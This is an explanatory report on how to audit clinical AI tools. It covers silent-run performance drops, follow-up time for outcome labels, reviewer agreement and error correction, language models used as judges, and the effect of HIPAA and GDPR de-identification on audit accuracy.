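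An experiment at Stanford in early 2023 found larger gaps. Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predicted whether a blood test would be abnormal and compared the results with earlier estimates from stored data. The live AUROC was 0.01 to 0.08 lower for all 12 models. For sodium, it fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The stored data dated from 2015 to 2021, so the researchers could not separate the effect of late entries from changes in patients and care, or from errors in matching the two data sources.

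The problem persists, although these were conventional models and hospitals have since become more familiar with it. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* reports that, at a British hospital trust, data from preassessment and booking forms were 85–95% complete in old records but only 45–55% complete when the model ran live. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports differences in the model's inputs even after the researchers carefully matched stored and live data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a newer system that uses AI agents to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. It also scored lower in a three-month silent run than on stored cases, which its developers attribute to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and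 in the mix of patients.

Later information can make a system look worse. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) evaluated clinical AI on decisions made partway through a case, using either the complete record or information released step by step. The accuracy of the final diagnoses did not change, but it recorded 5,700 failures with complete records and 4,321 with stepwise release. Most of the additional failures were claims that the evidence available at that point did not support. An auditor who supplied the complete record would have blamed the system for using information that the auditor should have withheld.

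The best remedy is to save the inputs when the tool runs. At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues stored each prediction with its time, the patient's identifier and the data the model had received. A separate program added the correct answer when it became known. Auditors can then score the original output without rebuilding the inputs.

If a hospital has no such logs, it has to rebuild the record using the time each item became available. Using the time of the event is less accurate. *EHR2Trace* found that treating every diagnosis from a hospital stay as if doctors had known it on admission inflated the results more than filtering by event time did.

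To audit a tool that searches documents or remembers earlier conversations, an auditor needs more than the patient's old record. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) argues that a test describes a past system only if the documents, the model and the stored history were all available at the time. For example, an auditor might restore a patient's August record but leave the tool connected to a treatment guideline published in September. The auditor would then learn little from the tool's answers about the advice clinicians saw in August.

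### Leaving time for outcomes

The inputs must stop at the moment the tool ran, but the labels often need information from much later. Suppose reviewers can confirm flagged errors from the notes straight away, but can identify missed errors only if the patient returns within 90 days. A clinic that extracts its July to September visits on 30 September has the full 90 days of follow-up for the first visits and none for the last. If returns are spread evenly over the 90 days, about half the missed errors will still be undetected. In the example of 10,000 cases, the clinic would count 95 misses instead of 190 and calculate a sensitivity of 68% instead of 51%.

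The clinic could wait until at least 29 December to extract the data, or leave out the most recent visits. It should not keep only the recent visits that already have a label. A visit gets its label within days if the patient comes back after a week, but only after the full 90 days if the patient stays well, so nearly every recent visit in the audit would be one that had a bad outcome.

Some labels take years to become available. Eisemann and colleagues allowed at least 200 days after each mammogram because the final paperwork on a cancer can take several months. That was long enough to count the cancers found at screening, but counting those that screening missed takes two to three years, because many are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

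The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening first reported that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than screening without it. The results on interval cancers came later. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that sensitivity was higher with AI and that there were 12% fewer interval cancers, though this second difference was not statistically significant. A hospital auditing a similar tool could publish the tool's positive predictive value within a year, but would have to wait for the interval cancers to report how many cancers the tool had missed.

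## Whether reviewers reading records reach the right label

Interval cancers eventually reveal what a mammogram missed, but often no later event can show whether advice about a drug was sound. The label then depends on the judgement of the physicians who read the record, and any mistakes they make become errors in the audit. Continuous monitoring has the same weakness because it needs the same kind of labels every month.

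### How adjudication works

A careful study by Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026), compared three AI models with nurses at judging how urgently 657 patients at a hospital in Lille needed care. The study used France's national triage scale, which runs from 1 (immediate threat to life) to 6 (not urgent). Three senior emergency physicians each read the transcript of the patient's interview with the nurse, along with the vital signs and basic details, and independently chose a level.

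The physicians did not see the nurse's choice, the models' answers or what later happened to the patient. Hiding the outcome matters because a reviewer who knows that a patient ended up in intensive care may judge the early signs to be more alarming than they were.

The physicians disagreed about 155 of the 657 patients (24%). They met to discuss those cases, without knowing which ratings had differed, and settled each by majority vote. After the vote, a patient on whom the physicians split two to one counts the same as one on whom all three agreed. An audit can show this difference by reporting how many cases were disputed and whether excluding them changes the result.

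Reviewers also need a way to say that they cannot determine the answer from a record. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems audit patient records, allows four answers: yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. More records could resolve a case with too little data, but not an ambiguous one.

The practice cases that reviewers score beforehand can also spread a mistake. If the trainer is wrong about a drug's maximum dose, every reviewer may learn the same error.

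### What kappa measures

Suppose two physicians read the same 100 visits, and each marks ten as containing a treatment error.

| | Second physician: error | Second physician: no error |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: error | 6 | 4 |
| First physician: no error | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 visits, which sounds impressive. But if each had marked 10% of the visits at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

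κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Lille, Fleiss' kappa, the version for three or more reviewers, was 0.72. For graded scales, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Lansiaux and colleagues compared the models with the physicians using weights that count a gap of four levels 16 times as much as a gap of one.

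Kappa can be very low when errors are rare, even if reviewers usually agree. If each physician had marked only six visits, with two in common, they would still have agreed on 92 of the 100, but kappa would have fallen to 0.29. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, would be about 0.9 in both cases. Auditors can avoid this confusion by publishing the four counts.

Raw agreement, by contrast, can be high even when a tool misses many cases. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports that an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs) agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans but missed 15% of the confirmed cases.

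Even a kappa of 1 does not prove that reviewers are right. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and nobody writes it down. Two reviewers who read the note will both mistakenly approve a prescription for penicillin.

### How reviewer error changes the result

Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 5% of 10,000 visits. A reviewer recognises 80% of the wrong advice (sensitivity) and passes 95% of the sound advice (specificity). The reviewer marks as wrong 400 of the 500 visits with wrong advice and 475 of the 9,500 with sound advice. The audit therefore reports an error rate of 8.75%, and the advice was sound in more than half of the visits it counts as errors.

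Using more reviewers helps if they make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for counting an error | Wrong advice marked (of 500) | Sound advice marked (of 9,500) | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer marks it | 400 | 475 | 8.75% |
| Two reviewers both mark it | 320 | 24 | 3.4% |
| At least two of three mark it | 448 | 69 | 5.2% |

A majority vote of three reviewers comes close to the true 5%. But reviewers who read the same incomplete note, or who trained on the same wrong answer, tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct those.

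An auditor who knows how accurate the reviewer is can also work backwards from the reported rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the standard formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0375 ÷ 0.75, or 5%.

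The correction is reliable only if the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is. Suppose the clinic tests the reviewer on 200 visits with sound advice, and the reviewer passes 190. The 95% confidence interval for specificity then runs from about 91% to 97%. Across that range, the corrected error rate rises from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to nearly 8%. A mistake about sensitivity matters less here, since the corrected rate would be 5.8% if sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, and 4.4% if it were 90%.

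The clinic also needs to know the right answers to those 200 test visits. If the answers come from a panel of senior physicians, the formula corrects the reviewer towards the panel's opinion, even when the panel is wrong.

### Reviewers who can see the tool's answer

Some reviewers' mistakes depend on the tool itself. Suppose a different tool flags visits that may contain a treatment error, catching 80% of the real errors and wrongly flagging 3% of the other visits. The same reviewer checks 10,000 visits, 5% of which contain an error, first without seeing the flags and then with them. With the flags visible, we assume the reviewer accepts the tool's answer in half of the cases where they would otherwise disagree with it.

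| | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 80% | 58% |
| Measured by a reviewer who cannot see the flags | 38% | 49% |
| Measured by a reviewer who can see them | 65% | 74% |

The reviewer who cannot see the flags makes the tool look worse than it is, because the tool's correct outputs count as errors when the reviewer is wrong. Letting the reviewer see the flags introduces incorporation bias, which makes the flags look far more reliable than they are. Here that bias happens to bring the measured sensitivity closer to the truth, but an auditor could not count on that.

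In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a mobile tool in eastern Taiwan that sorts findings in photographs of the mouth into green, yellow and red, where red means that a specialist should see the patient. Three specialists judged 4,283 images from 602 people and could see the tool's colours, whereas the Lille physicians could not see the models' answers. The specialists' kappa was 0.92, compared with 0.72 in Lille.

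Seeing the tool's answers may have contributed to this agreement, but the tasks also differed. More than 90% of the Taiwanese images showed no lesion, whereas the Lille physicians had to choose among several levels of urgency. The specialists rejected 56 of the tool's 68 red flags, so they weren't simply following it.

The tool's misses are harder to judge. The specialists found four high-risk lesions that the tool had not marked red, so its sensitivity was 75% (12 of 16). They had instructions to examine every image, but a green label may have made them look less closely. If they overlooked four more high-risk lesions, the sensitivity would be 60%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have inflated agreement between the tool and the specialists. The study also did not include a biopsy of every lesion, which would have been impractical and hard to justify in a screening programme.

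Their results also show that auditors should keep disputed cases, because leaving them out would have made the tool's red flags look more than twice as reliable. Where all three specialists agreed from the start, 10 of the tool's 22 red flags were right (45%). Across all cases, once the specialists had settled their disagreements, 12 of 68 were right (18%).

Auditors can't always hide the tool's output, because a reviewer who judges whether written advice was safe has to read it. But the reviewer can write down what they would have done before reading the advice.

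### Three judgements of the same care plans in Nigeria

Even careful, blinded reviewers know only what is in the record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by collecting judgements from physicians who had examined the patients, judgements from physicians who had only read the notes, and laboratory test results.

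Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. An on-site physician then examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the treatment, so no treatment was based on the model's advice.

The physician later compared the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without being told which one came after the model's feedback. The study covered 660 patients between January and May 2025. Until late February, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the researchers used only the 491 later patients for the blinded comparison. Their main tables of physicians' ratings include 450 of these patients.

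After receiving the feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The on-site physicians considered 64% of the original plans less than fully appropriate, and the feedback lowered that share by less than one percentage point. It reduced the share of plans with a missing drug from 38% to about 36%, but also led health workers to order more tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful.

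Three academic physicians from a university and teaching hospital in Kano then reviewed 59 of the patients, with two of them rating each case. They read both of the health worker's plans, the on-site physician's note and the test results, but never met the patients. The table shows how the feedback changed each group's ratings, in percentage points:

| Rating of the plan | On-site physicians, 450 patients | On-site physicians, 59 patients | Academics, same 59 patients |
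|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | −0.9 | −3.6 | −15.8 |
| Could cause short-term harm | −1.8 | −5.0 | −12.5 |
| Could cause long-term harm | −0.9 | −6.5 | −8.4 |

Only the academics' changes were statistically significant. Their individual ratings also differed from those of the on-site physicians. Agreement (kappa) between the on-site physician and the two academics on whether a plan could cause short-term harm was 0.06 and 0.03, barely better than chance. For long-term harm, it was about 0.3.

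The laboratory results were closer to the on-site physicians' view. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria (48% of patients, down from 52%). They also ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, but each set found only one additional case. The feedback did not significantly change how often patients would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions.

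#### Why the physicians disagreed

Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases and found that the model had led health workers to do more about it, which the academics valued more than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. Or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to a patient that blood pressure had little to do with the visit, or that the patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

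The clinic's priorities may also have played a part. The prompt made high blood pressure a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in the researchers' published example of feedback, for a patient with a painful leg, the model's first instruction was to recheck and manage her blood pressure. An academic could reasonably consider that good medicine, while a physician at the clinic could see it as a distraction.

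The academics had read the on-site physician's note, but they didn't know what the physician had noticed but not written down. Most retrospective reviewers, including those at Penda, are in the same position, and reviewers who receive redacted notes have even less information.

#### Limits of the finding

The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers chose cases where the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the change in the share of plans with errors overlap (about −13 to +6 points for the on-site physicians and −24 to −7 for the academics). The two groups differed more clearly on which plan would do less harm. The academics favoured the revised plan, while the on-site physicians had no significant preference.

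Blinding was imperfect too. When the on-site physicians guessed which plan came after the feedback, they were right 58% of the time. They tended to rate a plan higher if they thought the model had helped with it, although adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

The on-site physicians were not always right either. The study found 49 patients with anaemia, but the physicians had ordered a test for only four of them. They also judged each plan against their own diagnosis, so a plan that corrected a physician's mistake could have counted as an error.

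The study therefore shows that two groups of qualified physicians can disagree about whether a tool helps, even when both are blinded, but it does not show that the academics were wrong. Although an auditor can't re-examine last quarter's patients, they can check some of the reviewers' labels against laboratory results already on file.

### Language models as reviewers

Researchers increasingly use language models for some of the labelling to save physicians' time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used a model to judge the output of healthcare AI. Where the studies compared the model with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks.

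Models used as judges have their own biases. Li and colleagues report that these models may give higher ratings to the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or output from a related model. Auditors can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which system wrote each one and combining several judges. The bias toward related models is a particular concern because GPT-4o, the model used in Penda's tool, was also the most common judge in the review.

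A model can also be much stricter than physicians. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the Nigerian care plans, it rated 96% of the original plans as potentially causing short-term harm, compared with 52% for the on-site physicians. Both sets of ratings showed only a small, statistically insignificant improvement after the feedback. GPT-5's strictness would badly distort an estimate of how often plans are harmful, but it affects a comparison of two plans less because it applies to both.

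#### Labels from radiology reports

A language model has a simpler job when it only extracts an answer a physician has already written down. Aidoc, a company that sells AI for radiology, summarises a study of 11,999 chest scans from April 2023 to June 2024. A language model read the radiologist's report on each scan and recorded whether it mentioned a pulmonary embolism. The researchers compared these labels with the output of an AI tool that had analysed the scans, and radiologists reviewed the 373 cases (3.1%) where the two differed.

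In 111 of those cases, the tool found an embolism but the language model found none in the report. The system raised an alert for 29 of them, in which the radiologist had not engaged with the tool's result, and four of these turned out to be real embolisms. The researchers also monitored the rate of disagreement for drift, which they counted only if the rate stayed unusually high for seven days in a row. They found that a 2–3% drop in the tool's specificity would double or triple the disagreements, and they could detect this within about three weeks.

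If radiologists reread only the cases where the tool and the report disagree, they save a lot of reading, but they cannot find cases where both are wrong in the same way unless they also reread a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

Reviewers who read a report correctly can also reach the wrong label, because the report itself can be wrong. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024) describes a model that extracted embolism labels without error from 500 reports that people had also labelled. But in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm*, which covered 3,316 patients, radiologists' original reports missed 60 of 717 embolisms and the AI missed 23. The AI therefore found at least 37 of the 60, and an audit that took its labels from the reports would have counted those 37 as false alarms.

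Radiologists' reports are not independent labels if the radiologists can see the AI's answer before writing them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracked agreement between people and AI on chest X-rays at two NHS trusts over three months. Agreement was stable at one trust and rose at the other, which the researchers thought might reflect growing reliance on AI. An auditor who used those reports as labels could mistake the rise for an improvement in the tool.

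#### When several models agree

Chatrath and colleagues used three models from different companies to label 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. All three models gave the same answer to 556 of the questions. Clinicians checked a sample of the labels, and their answers matched all 46 unanimous labels in the sample but only 18 of the 24 where the models had split two to one. An audit could therefore send disputed cases to physicians first.

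The perfect score of 46 matches out of 46 is still compatible with up to 6% of unanimous labels being wrong, by the formula for a run of cases with no failures. The clinicians also worked from the models' own reports instead of searching the records themselves, so if all three models had overlooked the same laboratory result, the clinicians would probably have missed it too. When two clinicians judged the same cases, they agreed with each other on only 80% (κ = 0.69), and each agreed more closely with the models' label. The label may have been a good compromise, or the models' reports may have influenced both clinicians.

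### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

An audit can use a language model for most of the labels and physicians for a small random sample. Suppose a model labels 10,000 visits and marks 8% as containing an error. The model and the physicians both label another 500 visits, in which the model marks 9% and the physicians mark 6%. The model's rate is three points too high in this second group, so the auditor subtracts three points from the rate in the first:

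corrected rate = 8% − (9% − 6%) = 5%

This method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the model's labels to estimate the rate across many cases and the physicians' labels to measure how far the model is off. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that it is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It also doesn't require separate estimates of the model's sensitivity and specificity.

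How much it helps depends on how often the model and the physicians disagree about individual visits. Suppose that, of the 500 visits, the model alone marks 21 and the physicians alone mark 6.

| Method | Estimated error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 10,000 labels alone | 8% | 7.5–8.5% |
| Physicians' 500 labels alone | 6% | 3.9–8.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | 2.9–7.1% |
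| The same, with the model's labels at half weight | 5.5% | 3.9–7.1% |

The model's labels alone give a narrow interval around a biased figure. The basic correction removes the bias, but its interval is as wide as the one from the physicians' labels alone, so the model's 10,000 labels add almost no precision. Giving them half weight narrows the interval here to about what physicians would get by labeling 800 visits. A refinement called PPI++ sets this weight from the data.

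The method needs enough human labels to measure the model's error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that, with very few human labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, and sets a minimum of 15. That is far too few for rare errors. If physicians would mark 6% of visits, a sample of 15 has about a 40% chance of including none of them.

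The doubly labelled visits also have to be a random sample, not just the visits on which several models disagree. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in this area assumes that earlier answers do not affect which cases people label, although some newer methods relax this assumption.

Prediction-powered inference also treats the physicians' labels as correct. If these physicians had the same 95% specificity as the reviewer in the earlier example, they would mark 5% of visits as containing an error even if none did. The corrected rate of 5% could therefore consist entirely of their mistakes.

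## What is lost when protected health information is excluded

When a hospital removes details that could identify a patient, the physicians who label the cases can lose evidence about whether the tool was right. Some auditors instead drop every case that might contain such details, which can distort the result much more.

### What the law allows

A US hospital can often audit its own tool without removing any PHI. HIPAA lets healthcare providers use PHI for their own "health care operations", and the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations* counts quality assessment and improvement among these. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) adds that generalisable knowledge must not be the primary purpose of any resulting studies. The medical director of the clinic with the error-flagging tool could therefore ask staff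 physicians to read complete notes and decide whether to keep the tool. An audit designed mainly for publication would count as research and would normally need the patients' permission, a waiver from a review board, or data without identifiers.

Vendors and other contractors can also work with PHI on a hospital's behalf, under an agreement that limits what they do with it. To share records more widely, a hospital has several options:

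| Option | What the hospital removes | What can stay | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data set | Names, street addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers | Dates, town, state and ZIP code | The recipient signs a data use agreement |
| Safe Harbor | 18 types of identifier | Year, state, ages up to 89 and usually the first three digits of the ZIP code | The hospital does not know of a way to identify someone from the rest |
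| Expert Determination | Whatever the expert considers necessary | Possibly some exact dates or places | The expert documents that the risk of identification is very small |

The limited data set is still PHI, according to the text of the rule in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, but records that meet either of the other two standards are not.

HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) lists the 18 Safe Harbor identifiers:

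- names
- places smaller than a state
- dates, except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

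The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but treating clinicians' names can stay. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Expert Determination is more flexible, and HHS sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk. Some experts put an end date on their approval because new data sources could make patients easier to identify.

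The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent list. It excludes anonymous data but covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's identity and someone keeps the key separately. A hospital that holds the key still needs a legal basis for using the data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data can fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case concerned a parallel law for EU institutions, which uses the same definition.

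HIPAA is more permissive about keys. A hospital can keep a key and still treat the coded records as de-identified, as long as it doesn't disclose the key or derive the codes from information about the patients. A data set that meets HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard could therefore still be personal data if a hospital in Berlin held it.

### Why privacy advocates want identifiers removed

HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. With only birth year, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code, the combination is unique for about 0.04%. To identify someone from a unique combination, an intruder also needs a list with names on it. HHS gives the example of a voter register, which was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin.

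Removing the listed identifiers does not always hide a patient's identity. For example, a record might describe an unusually large multiple birth that newspapers also covered. HHS says a hospital aware of such coverage can't treat the record as de-identified. But a hospital may not know which details in a clinical story could let a neighbour or colleague recognise the patient.

Patients also lose control of their records after de-identification. HIPAA no longer restricts who may receive the data or for what purpose, and the hospital doesn't have to make recipients promise not to identify anyone. HHS acknowledges that a small risk of identification remains even when a hospital applies either de-identification method properly. Review boards commonly waive consent for retrospective audits, so patients have often not agreed to that risk, and nobody can get a psychiatric note back once it has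 spread.

Auditors can reply that a tool nobody has checked properly also puts patients at risk. The damage to an audit depends on which details the hospital removes and whether it first extracts what the auditors need.

### Dates

Safe Harbor removes every part of a visit date except the year, so an audit of visits from July to September 2024 can describe them only as visits in 2024. The auditors can't put the cases in order for a CUSUM chart or tell whether errors increased in September, when Penda added its new prompt. They also can't check whether each patient had the full 90 days of follow-up, or whether a nurse recorded an allergy before or after the doctor prescribed the drug.

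Reducing dates to years can make a child's age uncertain. A child born in 2023 and seen in 2024 could be one day old or nearly two years old, which matters a great deal to a reviewer judging a dose. The clinic can avoid this by calculating the age in months before removing the exact dates.

Date shifting preserves more information. The hospital picks a random number of days for each patient and moves all of that patient's dates by that number. A prescription on 1 August and an allergy entry on 3 August might become 12 May and 14 May. This keeps the order and the two-day gap but loses the real calendar dates. Safe Harbor also bars information derived from a listed identifier, so a hospital would be safer asking an expert to approve shifted dates.

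MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, shifts its dates in this way. Two patients with admission dates in 2150 may have been treated years apart, and the database gives the true period only to within about three years.

Shifting dates can also disguise a sudden failure. Suppose a tool's error rate jumps from 5% to 10% on 1 July, and the hospital shifts each patient's dates by up to six months in either direction. If the number of visits is steady, the error rate will appear to climb gradually from 5% in early January to 10% at the end of December. An auditor might blame slow changes in the patients instead of the faulty update that the vendor installed on 1 July.

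The hospital can prevent this by adding a few labels before it shifts the dates, such as the tool's version, the days of follow-up, and whether the visit came before or after the update. The auditors have to ask for these labels in advance, and a label for one update won't help them find a problem that nobody suspected.

### Places, ages and rare patients

Without exact locations, auditors can't check whether a tool fails more often in one neighbourhood, perhaps because its residents speak a language the tool handles badly. Grouping everyone aged 90 or over together matters less for most tools, though it could hide a problem in a service for very old patients.

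An expert may also remove a patient's whole record. HHS describes a data set with only one 25-year-old man from a certain area. Five such men live there, but the expert can't know that and recommends deleting the record to be safe. If an expert does this often, the audit loses its most unusual patients, and a tool trained on few such patients may be more likely to fail on them.

### Later outcomes

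Auditors often learn about a missed error only when the patient returns. If the hospital deletes the medical record number without replacing it, nobody can link that return visit to the patient's record in the audit. The hospital can instead give each patient a random code and keep the key. It could then look up return visits itself and send the auditors the codes of the patients who came back.

The code has to be independent of the patient's details. HHS gives an example of a code that isn't, one calculated from patient information by a standard formula (a hash function) without a secret key. Anyone could apply the same formula to a list of known patients and see which codes matched.

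Auditors can't tell from one hospital's random code that the same patient went to another hospital. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the tool flagged 200 of 390 errors, a sensitivity of 51%. If 30% of the 190 missed errors were discovered only at other hospitals, the auditors would count 133 misses and calculate a sensitivity of 60%.

Combining de-identified records from several hospitals can also count the same patient more than once, as FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) warns. The agency recommends linking records with a method that is chosen in advance and protects patients' privacy. Such methods typically compare scrambled versions of names and birth dates so hospitals can match records without revealing patients' identities to each other, though a misspelt name can still prevent a match.

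### Free text

A treatment error can depend on one phrase in a note, such as a relative's remark that the patient has stopped taking her tablets. Notes are also the hardest part of a record to de-identify. The Safe Harbor rules apply to both notes and database fields, but a name in a note isn't labeled as one. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. Software that misclassifies such text could leave in a date or delete a measurement. It might also delete "Addison" from "Addison's disease", which would remove the diagnosis.

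Removal software can catch nearly all identifiers and still leave many notes with one in them. Suppose each note contains five identifiers and the software misses each with the same probability, independently of the others. In an audit of 1,469 notes, the size of Penda's, the result would be:

| Identifiers caught | Notes with at least one left | Number of notes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 332 |
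| 99% | 5% | 72 |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 7 |

A phone number left in a note would probably identify someone, but a first name may not. A hospital choosing de-identification software should therefore ask what share of identifiers the software catches, what share of notes still contain one, and what kinds remain. It should also test the software on its own notes, because abbreviations differ between hospitals.

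Deleting too much can also make an audit less accurate. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a small language model distinguished two kinds of liver cancer using the preoperative records of 181 patients. The model was right for 92% of patients with the complete records, 86% when the researchers masked the conclusions and 79% when they left out the imaging. They weren't removing these passages for privacy, and a physician might cope better than a small model. But the drop shows how much a diagnosis can depend on a few lines of text, and a reviewer who can't see such lines may mark correct advice as wrong.

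### Dropping whole records

When an audit drops queries that contain protected health information, it loses the clinical questions in them and any errors the tool made in answering. Removing only the names and other identifiers would keep both in the audit, but dropping the whole query is easier and safer for privacy. The dropped queries are unlikely to be typical. A physician who pastes in half a patient's record is more likely to include a name or date than one who asks for the usual dose of a drug, and the longer query may also be harder to answer.

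Suppose physicians send 1,000 queries to a tool, and the auditors drop the 30% that might contain PHI.

| | Queries | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| Dropped | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |

The audit reports 4%, while the true rate is 5.8%. In general:

true rate = (share kept × error rate in kept cases) + (share dropped × error rate in dropped cases)

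If the auditors know nothing about the 300 dropped queries, the answers to them could all be right or all be wrong. The true error rate then lies between 2.8% and 32.8% (28 to 328 errors in 1,000). The width of this range equals the share of cases dropped, here 30 percentage points, so reviewing more of the kept cases doesn't narrow it. Dropping only 5% of the queries would give a range of 3.8% to 8.8%, if the error rate in the rest were still 4%.

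Without some evidence, the auditors cannot rule out an error rate of 15% or 20% among the dropped answers, though few people would believe that all of them were wrong. Staff who are allowed to see the full queries could review a random 100 of the 300 and report only the number of errors, so no patient's details would leave the organisation. If they found ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among the dropped queries would be about 5% to 18%. The overall rate would then be between about 4.3% and 8.1%.

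At a minimum, auditors should report how many cases they dropped for privacy and how these differed from the rest, for example in length, department or type of question. A reader can then work out how much higher or lower the audit's results could have been with those cases included.

### Real questions, filtered and rewritten

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used both filtering and rewriting in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They wanted to compare AI tools on questions that physicians ask in practice, instead of exam questions, and to publish the questions afterwards. The questions came from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool that receives more than a million a day from US physicians.

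The study used queries from one week in June 2026. It excluded follow-up questions, queries in other languages, tasks such as translation, and any query that might contain protected health information. It drew 100 of the remaining questions in each of 36 specialties, half of them with patient information. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then lightly rewrote every question, and OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models answered the rewritten versions.

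Physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which systems had written them. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions. The main analysis used answers shown without citations, which might have given the systems away. The score is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting as neither:

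| System | Accuracy | Source quality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence also came first for clinical usefulness, completeness and ease of checking. These scores measure which answers physicians preferred, so they can't show how often any of the systems gave dangerous advice.

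#### What filtering and rewriting may have changed

Feng and colleagues do not report how many queries the PHI filter removed, so readers can't calculate a range like the one above. The filter could affect the ranking if one system is better at short textbook questions and another at long descriptions of a patient.

The effect of rewriting is also uncertain. Claude's instructions were to change only very minor details, keep the same meaning and difficulty, and avoid copying the original word for word. They did not mention names, dates or other identifiers, so most of the privacy protection must have come from the filter.

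A language model that rewrites a question may also clean up its wording. At Penda, GPT-4o misread the abbreviation "FGC" in a clinician's note. If another model had first rewritten the note and spelled out the abbreviation correctly, the audit would have missed that failure. With an incorrect spelling-out, the audit would have attributed the other model's mistake to GPT-4o. A small change to a patient's age or kidney function could also change the right answer.

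The published examples suggest that some context may be missing. Half of the sampled questions were supposed to contain patient information, but only two or three of 20 random examples describe a particular patient's situation. One of the others asks what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a lung mass. The researchers may have defined patient information broadly, or the rewriting may have made some questions more general. OpenEvidence could find out by running the original and rewritten questions through the same systems and comparing the results.

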